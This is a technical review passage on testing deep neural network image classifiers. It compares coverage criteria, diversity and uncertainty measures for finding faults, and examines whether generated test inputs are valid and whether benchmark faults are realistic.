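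Input distribution coverage examines only the inputs. As *TEASMA* describes it, the method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Ideally each number represents one feature, such as the thickness or slant of a digit, but users cannot choose which features the autoencoder learns. An earlier criterion in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) divides each number's range into k equally likely sections and requires a test for every combination. With eight numbers and five sections, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Input distribution coverage instead uses combinatorial interaction testing, which requires tests only for combinations of a few features at a time. For pairs of features, the same example has 28 × 25 = 700 combinations, and a single test covers 28 of them.

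This criterion reveals when a test suite contains thick digits and slanted digits but none that are both. A test suite gets the same score for every network trained on the same data, so the score cannot show that a particular network handles thick, slanted digits unusually. The criterion also works only for inputs that resemble the training data. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) points out that invalid inputs can raise coverage under other criteria.

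### The case for a continuous measure

Almost all these criteria sort outputs or distances into categories. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that this discards what matters most about a network. They set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

1. It should describe a neuron's continuous output precisely.
2. It should take account of correlations between neurons. A line of code that doesn't run has no effect, but a neuron below the threshold can still influence the prediction, and neurons often rise and fall together.
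3. It should describe how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed, because neurons process an input jointly.
4. It should respond to density, meaning which combinations of outputs are common and which are rare.
5. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data.
6. It should run as matrix operations, which modern hardware does quickly. When Yuan and colleagues rewrote older criteria this way, the calculation became over 100 times faster.
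7. Updating the score for a new test should be cheap, because test generators do it constantly.
8. It should need no settings.

Their experience tuning an older criterion supports the last requirement. The criterion groups similar activation traces into clusters and counts them. A distance threshold of 10 suited a classifier of small photographs, but the ImageNet version needed a threshold 100 times larger, because otherwise every image formed a new cluster.

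The neuron with outputs of 1, 3, 9 and 12 illustrates the first requirement. If the last test gave 20 instead of 12, its multisection and boundary scores would stay exactly the same. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, would rise from about 19.7 to 54.7. Yuan and colleagues based their own criterion, Neural Coverage or NLC, on variance and on covariance, which measures how far two neurons vary together:

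NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) × Σ over i and j of |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|.

Here m is the number of neurons in the layer, nᵢ and nⱼ are the outputs of two of them, and a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. A higher total is supposed to mean a more diverse test suite. Yuan and colleagues judge NLC to be the only criterion that meets all eight requirements. This result is less impressive because they wrote the list and designed the criterion together, but most of the requirements are sensible in their own right.

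### What makes a number a coverage criterion?

The eight requirements leave out three properties that software testers usually take for granted. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that any coverage criterion should have them:

- **Monotonicity.** Adding tests never lowers the score. If suite X is part of suite Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y).
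- **Order independence.** The same tests give the same score in any order.
- **A known maximum.** Developers can set a target, see how far away it is and stop when they reach it.

Neuron coverage, the multisection and boundary criteria, top-k coverage and the MC/DC-inspired criteria have all three properties, because each measures how much of a finite list the tests have covered, and a new test can only add to that total. The list has to stay the same. If a tester always set U to the largest surprise so far, one very surprising image would widen all the buckets and could lower the surprise coverage. The maximum may be known but unreachable, as it is for the boundary coverage of a ReLU neuron. Kim and colleagues note that full coverage is impractical for ordinary software too, but developers can still aim for a reasonable share.

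NLC is not monotonic, because variance is an average and adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one, so it is at least as thorough, but its score is 37.5% lower.

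Yuan and colleagues noticed that adding tests can lower the variance, so they update the score only when it increases and discard the tests that would lower it. The score therefore depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and adding +5 and −5 doesn't change it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues ran the standard test sets through three image classifiers in 20 random orders. For small photographs, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the classifier. For ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. Typical variation across the 20 runs was much smaller, around 1% or less for the small photographs. An effect of this size would not matter when two suites' scores differ by a factor of two, as they often did in Yuan and colleagues'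 comparisons, but it could easily hide or reverse the benefit of adding a few hundred good tests.

Yuan and colleagues also suggest that a variance that stays constant or tends to fall is a sign that the tests have nearly fully explored the network's behaviour. This sign is unreliable because, as the example with four tests shows, repeating the same two images forever would also keep the variance constant.

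Finally, NLC has no upper limit, so there is no natural way to turn a score into a percentage. A developer can't tell from a score of 400 whether testing is nearly finished or has barely begun.

### What the sum of covariances hides

Kim and colleagues also object to how NLC reduces a table of covariances to one number. They give two example tables for three neurons. In one, neuron 1 varies with neuron 2, and neuron 2 with neuron 3. In the other, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 is independent. Both tables have the same sum, so NLC cannot distinguish the two patterns, although it was meant partly to capture correlation. The sum also counts each covariance between two different neurons twice, because it appears twice in the table.

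Adding the covariances can even give a narrower set of tests a higher score. Suppose two neurons are both at 0 on one test and both at 10 on another. Each variance is 25 and so is the covariance, which gives a layer score of (25 + 25 + 25 + 25)/4 = 25. Adding the two tests on which one neuron is at 0 and the other at 10 completes the four combinations, but lowers the covariance to 0 and the score to 12.5. The rule that only increases count would discard both new tests, even though they contain the unusual combinations that a criterion sensitive to correlation ought to score highly.

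Kim and colleagues instead propose using the determinant of the table, which reflects the volume that the outputs fill. In the example with two neurons, it rises from 0 to 625 when the new combinations are added. The determinant takes longer to compute, and it is zero whenever one neuron never varies or a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests. They acknowledge that it would not solve the problems with monotonicity, order or the missing maximum.

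Adding up the layers causes another problem. In all the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total, so the others hardly affected the score. This imbalance may come merely from the scale of the layers' outputs. Multiplying a hidden layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's incoming weights by 10 leaves a ReLU network's answers unchanged but makes the hidden layer's part of NLC 100 times larger. Multisection coverage would not change, because the training ranges would grow by the same factor. One could still defend giving the last layer the most weight, since later layers hold more abstract features and other methods often use the deepest layer anyway.

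Kim and colleagues recommend scoring each layer separately, much as software tools report coverage for each file. But there may be no clear way to rank two suites if one scores higher on an early layer and the other on a late one.

### Can a continuous measure work?

Kim and colleagues criticize NLC but accept much of the case for it. They agree that thresholds divide a neuron's outputs artificially, and they think NLC can still help guide automatic test generators, where a higher score is the only goal. They also accept that a continuous criterion could be monotonic and independent of order, perhaps by measuring volume, although it might be slow to compute and hard to express as a percentage. Experiments are needed to show whether a higher score under any of these coverage criteria means that the tests find more mistakes.

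A simple coverage measure for one neuron is the distance between its lowest and highest outputs in the tests. If the tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the distance is 20, and adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 doesn't change it, whatever order the tests run in. This measure needs no threshold, but two tests with outputs of 0 and 10 would fully cover a neuron whose training range is 0 to 10, even if no test produced an output in between. To give credit for the outputs in between, a tester has to choose how close two outputs can be before they count as the same, so the measure would again depend on a setting.

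## Does higher coverage reveal more mistakes?

Early evidence for neural-network coverage criteria came largely from adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues added such examples to standard test sets and found that most of their coverage scores rose. This suggested that a test suite with higher coverage would expose more mistakes. Researchers have disputed that conclusion ever since, mostly in experiments on image classifiers.

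### What else raises a coverage score

Adding adversarial examples to a test suite increases the number of inputs the network gets wrong, but it also makes the suite larger and introduces images unlike any in the training data. Any of these changes could raise coverage.

Coverage can rise simply because a test suite is larger. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) measured multisection coverage for ResNet-20, a classifier of small photographs. Coverage was 58.53% with 5,000 ordinary photographs. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50%. The increase from adversarial examples therefore doesn't show that coverage is sensitive to mistakes, and a fair comparison needs suites of equal size.

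It is harder to separate the effect of an image being unusual from the effect of the network getting it wrong. An attack moves an image away from the training data, so neurons may produce outputs they never produced in training, even if the network still answers correctly. If the only mistakes in an experiment are on unusual images, a criterion that only detects unusual images will seem to detect mistakes. This matters to the bank in the running example because such a criterion could miss a seven with a crossbar, an ordinary image that the network gets wrong.

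### Doubts in 2019

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) divided a network's behaviour into small compartments, as the finer coverage criteria do, and found adversarial examples almost everywhere. A search designed to find them will therefore succeed whether or not it also tries to reach new compartments, so its success is not evidence that higher coverage reveals more mistakes.

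In the first large study, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared whole networks. They trained 25 image classifiers, 14 on digits and 11 on small photographs. They then retrained each one three times, adding adversarial examples from a different attack each time, which gave them 100 networks including the originals. For each network, they measured the standard test set's coverage and estimated robustness in two ways, one of which was the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an image must change before the network's answer can change.

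The study compared the networks' coverage and robustness using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Neuron coverage and the CLEVER robustness score had correlations between −0.16 and −0.29, meaning that the network with higher coverage was less robust in roughly 58% to 65% of pairs. On digits, no other coverage criterion had a significant correlation with robustness. On photographs, only strong neuron activation coverage had a positive correlation, and it was weak.

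For these correlations, Dong and colleagues ran the same images through different networks, whereas a tester such as the bank has one network and wants to know which images to use. In a second analysis, closer to practice, they tested whether networks gained more robustness from retraining when the added adversarial examples had raised coverage more. They found no positive correlation for any criterion, and a negative one for top-k coverage on photographs. Results also varied with network design, and the GoogLeNet family often showed the opposite pattern to the others.

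### What happens when a search pushes coverage up?

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately raised neuron coverage. Four of their eight networks read digits, two classified photographs and two predicted steering angles. Each test suite started as 100 images, which were then altered by an attack. The attack's usual goal is to cause a wrong answer, and the researchers added a reward for spreading activity evenly across the neurons in a layer, which activates neurons that would otherwise stay inactive. They produced 2,095 suites by varying the strength of the reward and other settings.

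They then correlated neuron coverage, at four thresholds, with three qualities of a suite. For each quality they had 64 results and looked for strong positive correlations, of 0.7 or more:

| Quality | Strong positive results | Negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that the network got wrong | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of the network's answers over the labels | 3 | 21 |

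The result in the last row occurs because some digits activate more neurons than others, so a search can easily raise coverage by making every image look a little like those digits. In one experiment, the researchers started with 30 images of each digit, all of which the network classified correctly. After the search had raised coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of the images as "8".

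Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural images and more biased predictions. The evidence on defects is weaker than this suggests, because the experiment made finding defects compete with raising coverage. As the weight on the coverage reward rose from zero to its maximum, the attack's average success rate fell from 65% to 35%, as one would expect when a search has a second goal. The correlations between coverage and defects also averaged close to zero at most thresholds. The experiment is better evidence that neuron coverage is a poor goal than that high-coverage test suites are bad at finding mistakes.

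Their explanation of why neuron coverage is a poor goal applies more widely. Suppose one neuron in a driving network responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A single picture with both a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons, so adding a picture of a vehicle without a sign, or of an empty road, would not raise the score. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, and a test set can reach full neuron coverage with as few as one of them.

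Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, asked whether coverage helps to improve a network. According to a later replication by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yan's team used DeepHunter, a tool that randomly alters images and keeps those that raise coverage. They repeatedly retrained the network with increasing numbers of these images added to the training data. Coverage rose at every step, but none of their quality measures rose steadily with it. They also found that DeepHunter exposed fewer failures than projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that uses the network's gradients to find a damaging change.

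### Suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues controlled for suite size throughout their main experiment. They used nine network-dataset pairs, with data including digits, photographs, steering angles and spoken words. For each pair and each attack, they built 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, and repeated this with smaller suites. They calculated Spearman's correlation between the suites' coverage and their share of adversarial inputs. This is +1 if the two measures rank the suites identically, −1 if one ranking reverses the other, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

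FGSM is a quick attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount, and C&W is a slower one that looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the input.

| Network and attack | Neuron coverage | Multisection coverage | Strong activation coverage | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (digits), FGSM | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| LeNet-5 (digits), C&W | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
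| ResNet-20 (10 classes), FGSM | −0.34 | −0.33 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-20 (10 classes), C&W | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32 (100 classes), C&W | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet), C&W | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Across the 29 combinations of network and attack, multisection coverage had a correlation of 0.4 or more only once and a significantly negative one 13 times. Strong neuron activation coverage did best among the criteria based on individual neurons, with five correlations of 0.4 or more. But for ResNet-20 its correlation fell from 0.72 with FGSM, the cruder attack, to 0.14 with the subtler one. The criterion was responding to how unusual the images were. Chen and colleagues explain that FGSM isn't designed to keep its images close to the originals, so they are more likely to push neurons outside their training range.

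The version of surprise coverage that estimates how densely the training data surround an input was more promising, with correlations of at least 0.4 on five of the nine pairings. However, the results depended heavily on the upper limit set for surprise. When the researchers lowered this limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation for LeNet-5 under FGSM fell from 0.91 to 0.08, and for ResNet-20 from 0.71 to −0.86. The change probably discarded many of the adversarial inputs that had produced the correlation. Testers have no guide to choosing the right limit, and cannot check their choice without already knowing which inputs the network gets wrong.

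The results most relevant to the bank come from test suites without adversarial inputs, for which Chen and colleagues correlated coverage with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. About 74% of the correlations were not significant, 21% were positive but weak, and 5% were negative. None reached 0.4. They point out that a correlation is hard to detect in accurate networks, because every suite has nearly the same small number of mistakes. Their LeNet-5, for example, would misclassify about 13 of 1,000 digits. This explanation is weaker for their two ImageNet classifiers, which got about a third of the photographs wrong and still had correlations between −0.21 and 0.19.

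### Diversity against coverage

These studies may have counted the wrong thing, and a criterion that rewards variety might do better if each fault were counted only once. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* tested this idea in 2021 on six pairings of a network and an image dataset, counting each cluster of similar mispredictions as one fault.

The study also checked whether the clusters behave like faults. For each of the ten largest clusters, the researchers retrained the network with 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the remaining images and on images from other clusters. One photograph classifier got 67% of the remaining images right, compared with 28% of those from other clusters. For another, the figures were 69% and 30%. Images in a cluster seem to share a cause, though the improvement on other clusters suggests that the causes overlap.

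The study's best measure of variety, geometric diversity, needs no access to the network under test. A separate network, VGG-16, turns each image into a list of numbers describing its features. If V is the table with one row per image, then

diversity = det(V × Vᵀ),

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. If the second image has features (0.9, 0.1) instead, so that it nearly duplicates the first, the score drops to 0.01.

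The researchers drew 60 random suites at each of several sizes between 100 and 1,000 images and calculated Spearman's correlation between diversity and the number of faults found. For four of the pairings, the correlations lay between 0.25 and 0.39 at every size. The correlations between coverage and faults were erratic; for boundary coverage on LeNet-1, the correlation was −0.30 with suites of 100 images and +0.32 with suites of 200. Some coverage criteria matched diversity in a few cases, such as top-k coverage on one photograph classifier, but no criterion did so consistently.

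Diversity correlated with faults more strongly than coverage did, but its correlation of 0.3 is weak by the scale that Chen and colleagues used, and a tester who chose the more diverse of two suites would often choose the one that finds fewer faults. The advantage also depends on counting faults as clusters of mispredictions. In preliminary experiments, the researchers used the plain share of mispredictions instead, and neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with it. Diversity and the clusters both use features from VGG-16, which could explain why they agree. To test this, the researchers clustered all the test images, whether classified correctly or not, for two of the pairings. Suites that covered more of these clusters did not find significantly more faults, which makes that explanation less likely.

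### The case for coverage

Yang and colleagues repeated Yan and colleagues' experiments with a larger network and added a collection of satellite images. Their results cast further doubt on coverage but also provide the best argument for it. Gradient-based attacks again exposed significantly more failures than DeepHunter did, but the failures were different. Retraining a network on gradient-based adversarial examples did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and on average made the network slightly but significantly worse on them.

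Yan and colleagues had suggested that this was because DeepHunter can rotate, shear and blur images, and gradient-based attacks do not. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by restricting one version of DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels. Retraining with gradient-based attacks helped no more against this version than against one that could only move, resize, rotate, shear and blur images. A developer who uses only gradient-based attacks could therefore miss real weaknesses.

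DeepHunter makes its images by random alteration and uses coverage only to decide which ones to keep, so coverage may not explain its results. Yang and colleagues compared mispredicted images that raised coverage with mispredicted images that did not. Networks retrained on the two kinds showed no significant difference on any of 11 quality measures. The lowest p-values were 0.079, so a modest difference remains possible, but the finding suggests that DeepHunter's results come mostly from the random alterations. A direct test would run the same alterations without the coverage filter and check whether the failures are any easier to repair.

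Two newer criteria have more favourable results from their own developers. According to Kim and colleagues, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) found that their criterion, input distribution coverage, correlated strongly with fault detection. It measures combinations of features in the images, so it is more like geometric diversity than neuron coverage, and its success fits the idea that variety in the inputs matters more than variety in the neurons. Yuan and colleagues reported that the other criterion, NLC, the continuous measure based on how neurons' outputs vary together, outperformed older criteria both at judging test suites and at guiding the generation of new tests. Kim and colleagues accept the design of the generation experiments but dispute the rest.

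### Judging a criterion when nobody knows the better suite

To show that NLC judges test suites well, Yuan and colleagues needed pairs of suites for which they already knew the better one. They had no independent measure of quality, so they constructed suites and assumed a ranking:

- The standard test set of 10,000 images should score higher than 100,000 noisy copies of just 100 of those images, and these should score higher than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images.
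- A suite of successful adversarial examples should score higher than the standard test set.
- The standard test set should score higher than 1,000 of its images with adversarial changes that leave the network's predictions as they were.

Many older criteria ranked successful adversarial examples above the standard test set, but only NLC ranked the standard test set above altered images that caused no new mistakes. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the other criteria respond to how dissimilar the altered images are, not to how well they reveal faults. This comparison is a clever way to separate how unusual an image is from whether it causes mistakes, and it supports the suspicion about the early evidence regardless of NLC's own merits.

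This is a flawed way to choose the best coverage criterion. Kim and colleagues object that coverage is not the same as finding faults. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a crash may run very little of the program, while a thorough suite can run most of it without triggering one. Similarly, a suite made up entirely of adversarial examples could reveal many mistakes and still leave most normal behaviour untested. A good coverage criterion might then give that suite a low score, which the assumed ranking would count as a failure of the criterion.

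Kim and colleagues also challenge the assumption that altered images are useless if the predictions stay the same. Such changes push images closer to the border between two labels, where a slightly different network might answer differently. To test this, they took 101 mutants (slightly modified versions) of a photograph classifier and counted how many each test suite "killed", meaning that its results distinguished the mutant from the original. The standard test set killed 44, and the supposedly weaker suite of altered images killed 46.

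This is a modest counterexample to the idea that such changes always weaken a suite, since the gap is two mutants out of 101 and could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues also describe altering the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered only 1,000 images and based their ranking partly on the standard set being ten times larger. The experiment shows that the altered images are about as good as the originals when both suites are full size, but not that 1,000 altered images would beat 10,000 ordinary ones.

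The ranking by diversity did worse. Kim and colleagues compared the network's average neuron outputs on each suite with those on the full test set. A random choice of 100 images was very close to the full set, and so was a suite of noisy copies made from 100 well-chosen images. When all 100 images came from one cluster of similar images, the difference was more than a hundred times larger. So noisy copies of a few images aren't necessarily narrow when measured by neuron outputs. But matching the average is an easy test of diversity to pass, because 100 images could reproduce the average outputs of 10,000 without including, for example, any crossed sevens.

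Another way to compare criteria, taken from ordinary software testing, is to check whether one subsumes another, meaning that every test suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, full sign-sign coverage subsumes neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. Kim and colleagues expect that most criteria for neural networks do not subsume each other. Even when one does, the stricter criterion does not necessarily find more faults.

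They propose building a series of suites in which each contains all the tests of the one before. The last suite is then at least as strong as the first, without any assumption about diversity, and researchers can measure how sensitively each criterion responds. But the suites also grow, so size is again a confounder. Any criterion that never falls when tests are added, even a simple count of the images, will rank the suites correctly. The method is informative only if researchers add different kinds of images in equal numbers and check the result against known faults, preferably real ones. Kim and colleagues recommend basing comparisons on real faults, and using artificial ones until someone collects a large enough set.

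### Three uses for a coverage score

The evidence differs between coverage as a stopping rule, as a guide for generating tests and as a way to choose inputs for labelling.

Almost no evidence supports using coverage to decide when to stop testing. The bank would need to know that a suite with, say, 80% coverage leaves few serious mistakes undiscovered. None of these studies established such a level for any criterion, and weak correlations in suites of equal size make it unlikely that one exists for neuron coverage. Scores on finer criteria can depend mainly on the amount of testing. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with ResNet-20, doubling the number of ordinary photographs added six percentage points of multisection coverage, but a tester could not tell from the score whether the next 5,000 would be worth the effort.

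Coverage may work better as a guide for generating tests, because a generator only uses it to choose new inputs to try, and the score doesn't have to mean the same thing for every network. DeepHunter and gradient-based attacks expose different failures, which is a good reason to use more than one kind of search. But the case for including coverage remains weak until a search that uses it outperforms the same search without it in the same computing time. Measuring coverage adds to that time. On average, Chen and colleagues needed 4 minutes to measure neuron coverage for 1,000 inputs, 8 minutes for multisection coverage and 15 minutes for the distance-based version of surprise coverage.

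For choosing which inputs to label, there is a simpler alternative. Suppose the bank has a million unlabelled digits and can pay people to label 1,000. A classifier's final outputs usually form a list of probabilities, one per label, and an uncertainty score measures how undecided they are. The simplest score is one minus the highest probability. DeepGini, a method that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses

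uncertainty = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities. If the network gives a digit a probability of 0.5 of being a 1 and 0.5 of being a 7, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 the score is about 0.04. The bank would label the digits with the highest scores first.

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, compared uncertainty scores with coverage on four tasks, using eight test sets and 32,200 trained networks. They confirmed an earlier finding that DeepGini ranks mispredicted inputs earlier than neuron coverage or surprise coverage does. Even simpler scores, such as the highest probability alone, did equally well. This is strong evidence against using coverage to prioritize tests, especially since uncertainty scores need only the outputs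 that the network computes anyway.

Uncertainty does better because a digit to which the network assigns almost equal probabilities of being a 1 or a 7 has a good chance of being misclassified, whereas a digit can activate a rarely used neuron and still be an obvious 4. But the method misses confident mistakes. If the network classifies a crossed seven as a 4 with a probability of 0.99, that image will be near the back of the labelling queue. And if the network's predictions for crossed sevens are uncertain, the bank may spend much of its budget labelling hundreds of examples of the same problem. Geometric diversity could reduce this repetition by spreading the labels over images that differ from one another. To find confident mistakes, the bank would have to label some digits at random.

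## Are the test inputs valid and the faults realistic?

Suppose a test generator turns a handwritten 5 into a 6 and the network classifies it as a 6. The tool still uses 5 as the correct label, so it reports a mistake although the network is right. A planted fault can also mislead researchers if it behaves unlike accidental faults. Most of the evidence on coverage comes from altered images and planted faults, so it matters how closely they resemble real images and faults.

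### How generators alter an image

Ordinary programs often check their inputs. A square-root function, for example, can reject a negative number. A network that classifies animals has no such check and will name an animal even when given a picture of a car. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) therefore rely on human judgement and count an input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, even if it looks unrealistic. For most generators, the new image must also keep the label of its seed, the image they started from, because they use that label as the test oracle.

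DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Small changes usually leave an image recognisable, but they can add up, and DeepXplore's lighting effect turned some digits almost completely white or black. Both tools also produce images close to their seed images, so they cannot test handwriting styles that the seeds lack.

DeepJanus changes a model of the input. For an image of a digit, the model is a vector drawing. DeepJanus adjusts the numbers that control the drawing's shape, then turns the result back into pixels. This works well if the drawing captures everything that matters about the image. Riccio and Tonella found no such model for everyday photographs. Even with a good model, a large enough adjustment can turn one digit into another.

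Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use generative models, which are networks that learn to produce images like those in their training data. Sinvad changes one of the numbers from which its model builds an image, while Feature Perturbations changes values in the model's first layers. Both can create images very different from any seed image, but a small change to these values can produce a convincing picture of something else or a jumble of textures.

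### What people saw in the images

Riccio and Tonella used each tool to generate 100 mispredicted images from MNIST, 100 from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 20 from ImageNet, except that they did not run DeepJanus on ImageNet. Every seed image showed a 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and a pizza for ImageNet. They recruited 220 people online and showed each image to two of them, who chose a label or answered that the image didn't belong to the task. The first figure in the table is the share of images that people judged valid, excluding those on which the two disagreed. The second is the share of valid images that kept the seed's label.

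| Tool | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |

A tool can generate mostly valid images that rarely keep their original label. People judged 90% of Sinvad's house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. For the other 91%, the tool compared the network's answer with the wrong label, so its count was a poor measure of the network's actual mistakes. DLFuzz makes only slight changes, but even it kept the label in only half of its valid house numbers. Some of these images may have been hard to read to begin with, since the two assessors disagreed about 27% of them.

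The ImageNet results are less certain because a perfect score on 20 images is still compatible with a failure rate of about 14%, and pizza may be an unusually easy class. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compared newer generators, including diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. Diffusion models preserved more than 86% of labels for pizzas but only about half for teddy bears. When the changes to CIFAR-10 images were large, diffusion models preserved up to 32 times as many labels as generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design that trains an image generator against a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones. On the simpler MNIST and SVHN images, GANs often did as well or better. The best generator therefore depends on the task, and a developer can't assume that a newer one preserves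 labels.

Invalid inputs may be a bigger problem when testing better classifiers. In an earlier experiment that Riccio and Tonella mention, images that caused mistakes in a good network were more likely to be invalid than those that caused mistakes in a poor one, probably because a generator has to change an image more before a good network gets it wrong.

### Can a program check validity?

Researchers have built automatic validity checks to spare people this work. Riccio and Tonella tested two, SelfOracle and DAIV. Both train a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, on the same data as the classifier. The autoencoder should reconstruct images less accurately when they differ from that data, so the checks reject images that it reconstructs badly.

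SelfOracle sets the limit by estimating how reconstruction errors vary in the training data and letting the user choose what share of ordinary images to reject, which was 0.01% in this study. DAIV also needs a collection of unrelated images, such as clothes for a digit reader, and sets the limit that best separates them from the training data.

On average, the checks agreed with people on 78% of the images, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people had judged 819 of the 914 images valid, so a check that accepted every image would have agreed with them on about 90%.

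The checks rejected valid inputs and accepted invalid ones. DAIV rejected 65 of DeepXplore's 75 valid digits and accepted all 18 invalid ones. Most MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, and a little noise there doesn't bother people but makes an image unlike those the autoencoder was trained on. Both checks rejected all 46 of DeepJanus's valid house numbers, which were black and white, unlike the training photographs. On ImageNet, both accepted every image, including six that people had judged invalid. Riccio and Tonella think the autoencoder had learned so many small visual features that it could reconstruct almost any picture.

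This weakness is serious for the bank in the running example, because these checks measure how closely an image resembles the training data. If the training data contained few sevens with a crossbar, the autoencoder might reconstruct the crossbar badly, and the check would reject the image. The classifier may well misread crossed sevens for the same reason. Filtering the test suite could then remove the valid images that the bank most needs to test and overstate the classifier's accuracy.

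Neither check tests whether the label has changed. Riccio and Tonella suggest also training the autoencoder on slightly noisy images and using human judgements to teach it what an image means. Until such checks work better, the bank would need people to look at a random sample of the rejected images as well as the accepted ones.

### What do developers actually get wrong?

Most of the coverage experiments treated adversarial examples as the faults a test suite should find. An adversarial example shows that the network is wrong, but not why. Riccio and Tonella consider tiny pixel changes more relevant to security than to ordinary testing, because such changes rarely occur in use unless the camera malfunctions.

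For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) read 1,059 Stack Overflow discussions, bug reports and code changes to find out what goes wrong in development. Only 149 concerned faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 more examples. The taxonomy has 92 types of fault, 27 of which came only from the interviews. The researchers then asked another 21 people whether they had experienced these faults. For 13 of the 15 categories in the survey, at least half said they had, and 24% had experienced the least common one.

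The taxonomy includes coding errors, such as a missing layer; bad settings, such as an unsuitable learning rate; and data problems, such as skipped preprocessing or poor-quality training data. The bank's trouble with crossed sevens would be a data problem if the training set contained too few of them. An attack on a correctly trained network doesn't reproduce any of these faults, so a method's success at finding adversarial examples is weak evidence that it will find the faults.

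### How real are the "real" faults?

Several groups have collected real faults in benchmarks, each with a faulty program and a corrected one. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked 490 faults from five benchmarks against the forum posts and code changes they came from. They excluded 185, for example because the link no longer worked or the "fault" was really a how-to question. They then applied four conditions to the remaining 305:

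| Condition | Faults that met it |
|---|---|
| The faulty code matches the source | 161 (52.8%) |
| The fix matches the source | 222 (72.8%) |
| The training data match the source | 219 (71.8%) |
| The training data are realistic | 130 (42.6%) |
| All four | 47 (15.4%) |

Some mismatches were large. In one post, a user's network predicted zero whenever the correct value was negative. The benchmark's creators didn't have the user's chemistry data, so they took the list of correct values printed in the post, split it into eight columns and trained on that. In another case, the accepted answer corrected a single typo and raised accuracy from 10% to 95%, but the benchmark's fix also changed two activation functions and the batch size (the number of examples per training step). A repair tool that found only the typo would seem to have missed most of the fault.

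The overall figure of 15.4% is somewhat misleading because nearly half of the 305 faults came from SFData, a benchmark of tensor-shape faults. These occur when a program tries to combine arrays of incompatible sizes. People often report them with made-up data, and only 1 of the 142 met all four conditions. In the other four benchmarks, 46 of 163 faults met them, which is still only 28%. The share ranged from 2 of 36 in DeepFD to 29 of 68 in Defects4ML, the only benchmark not built to evaluate its creators' own tool or study.

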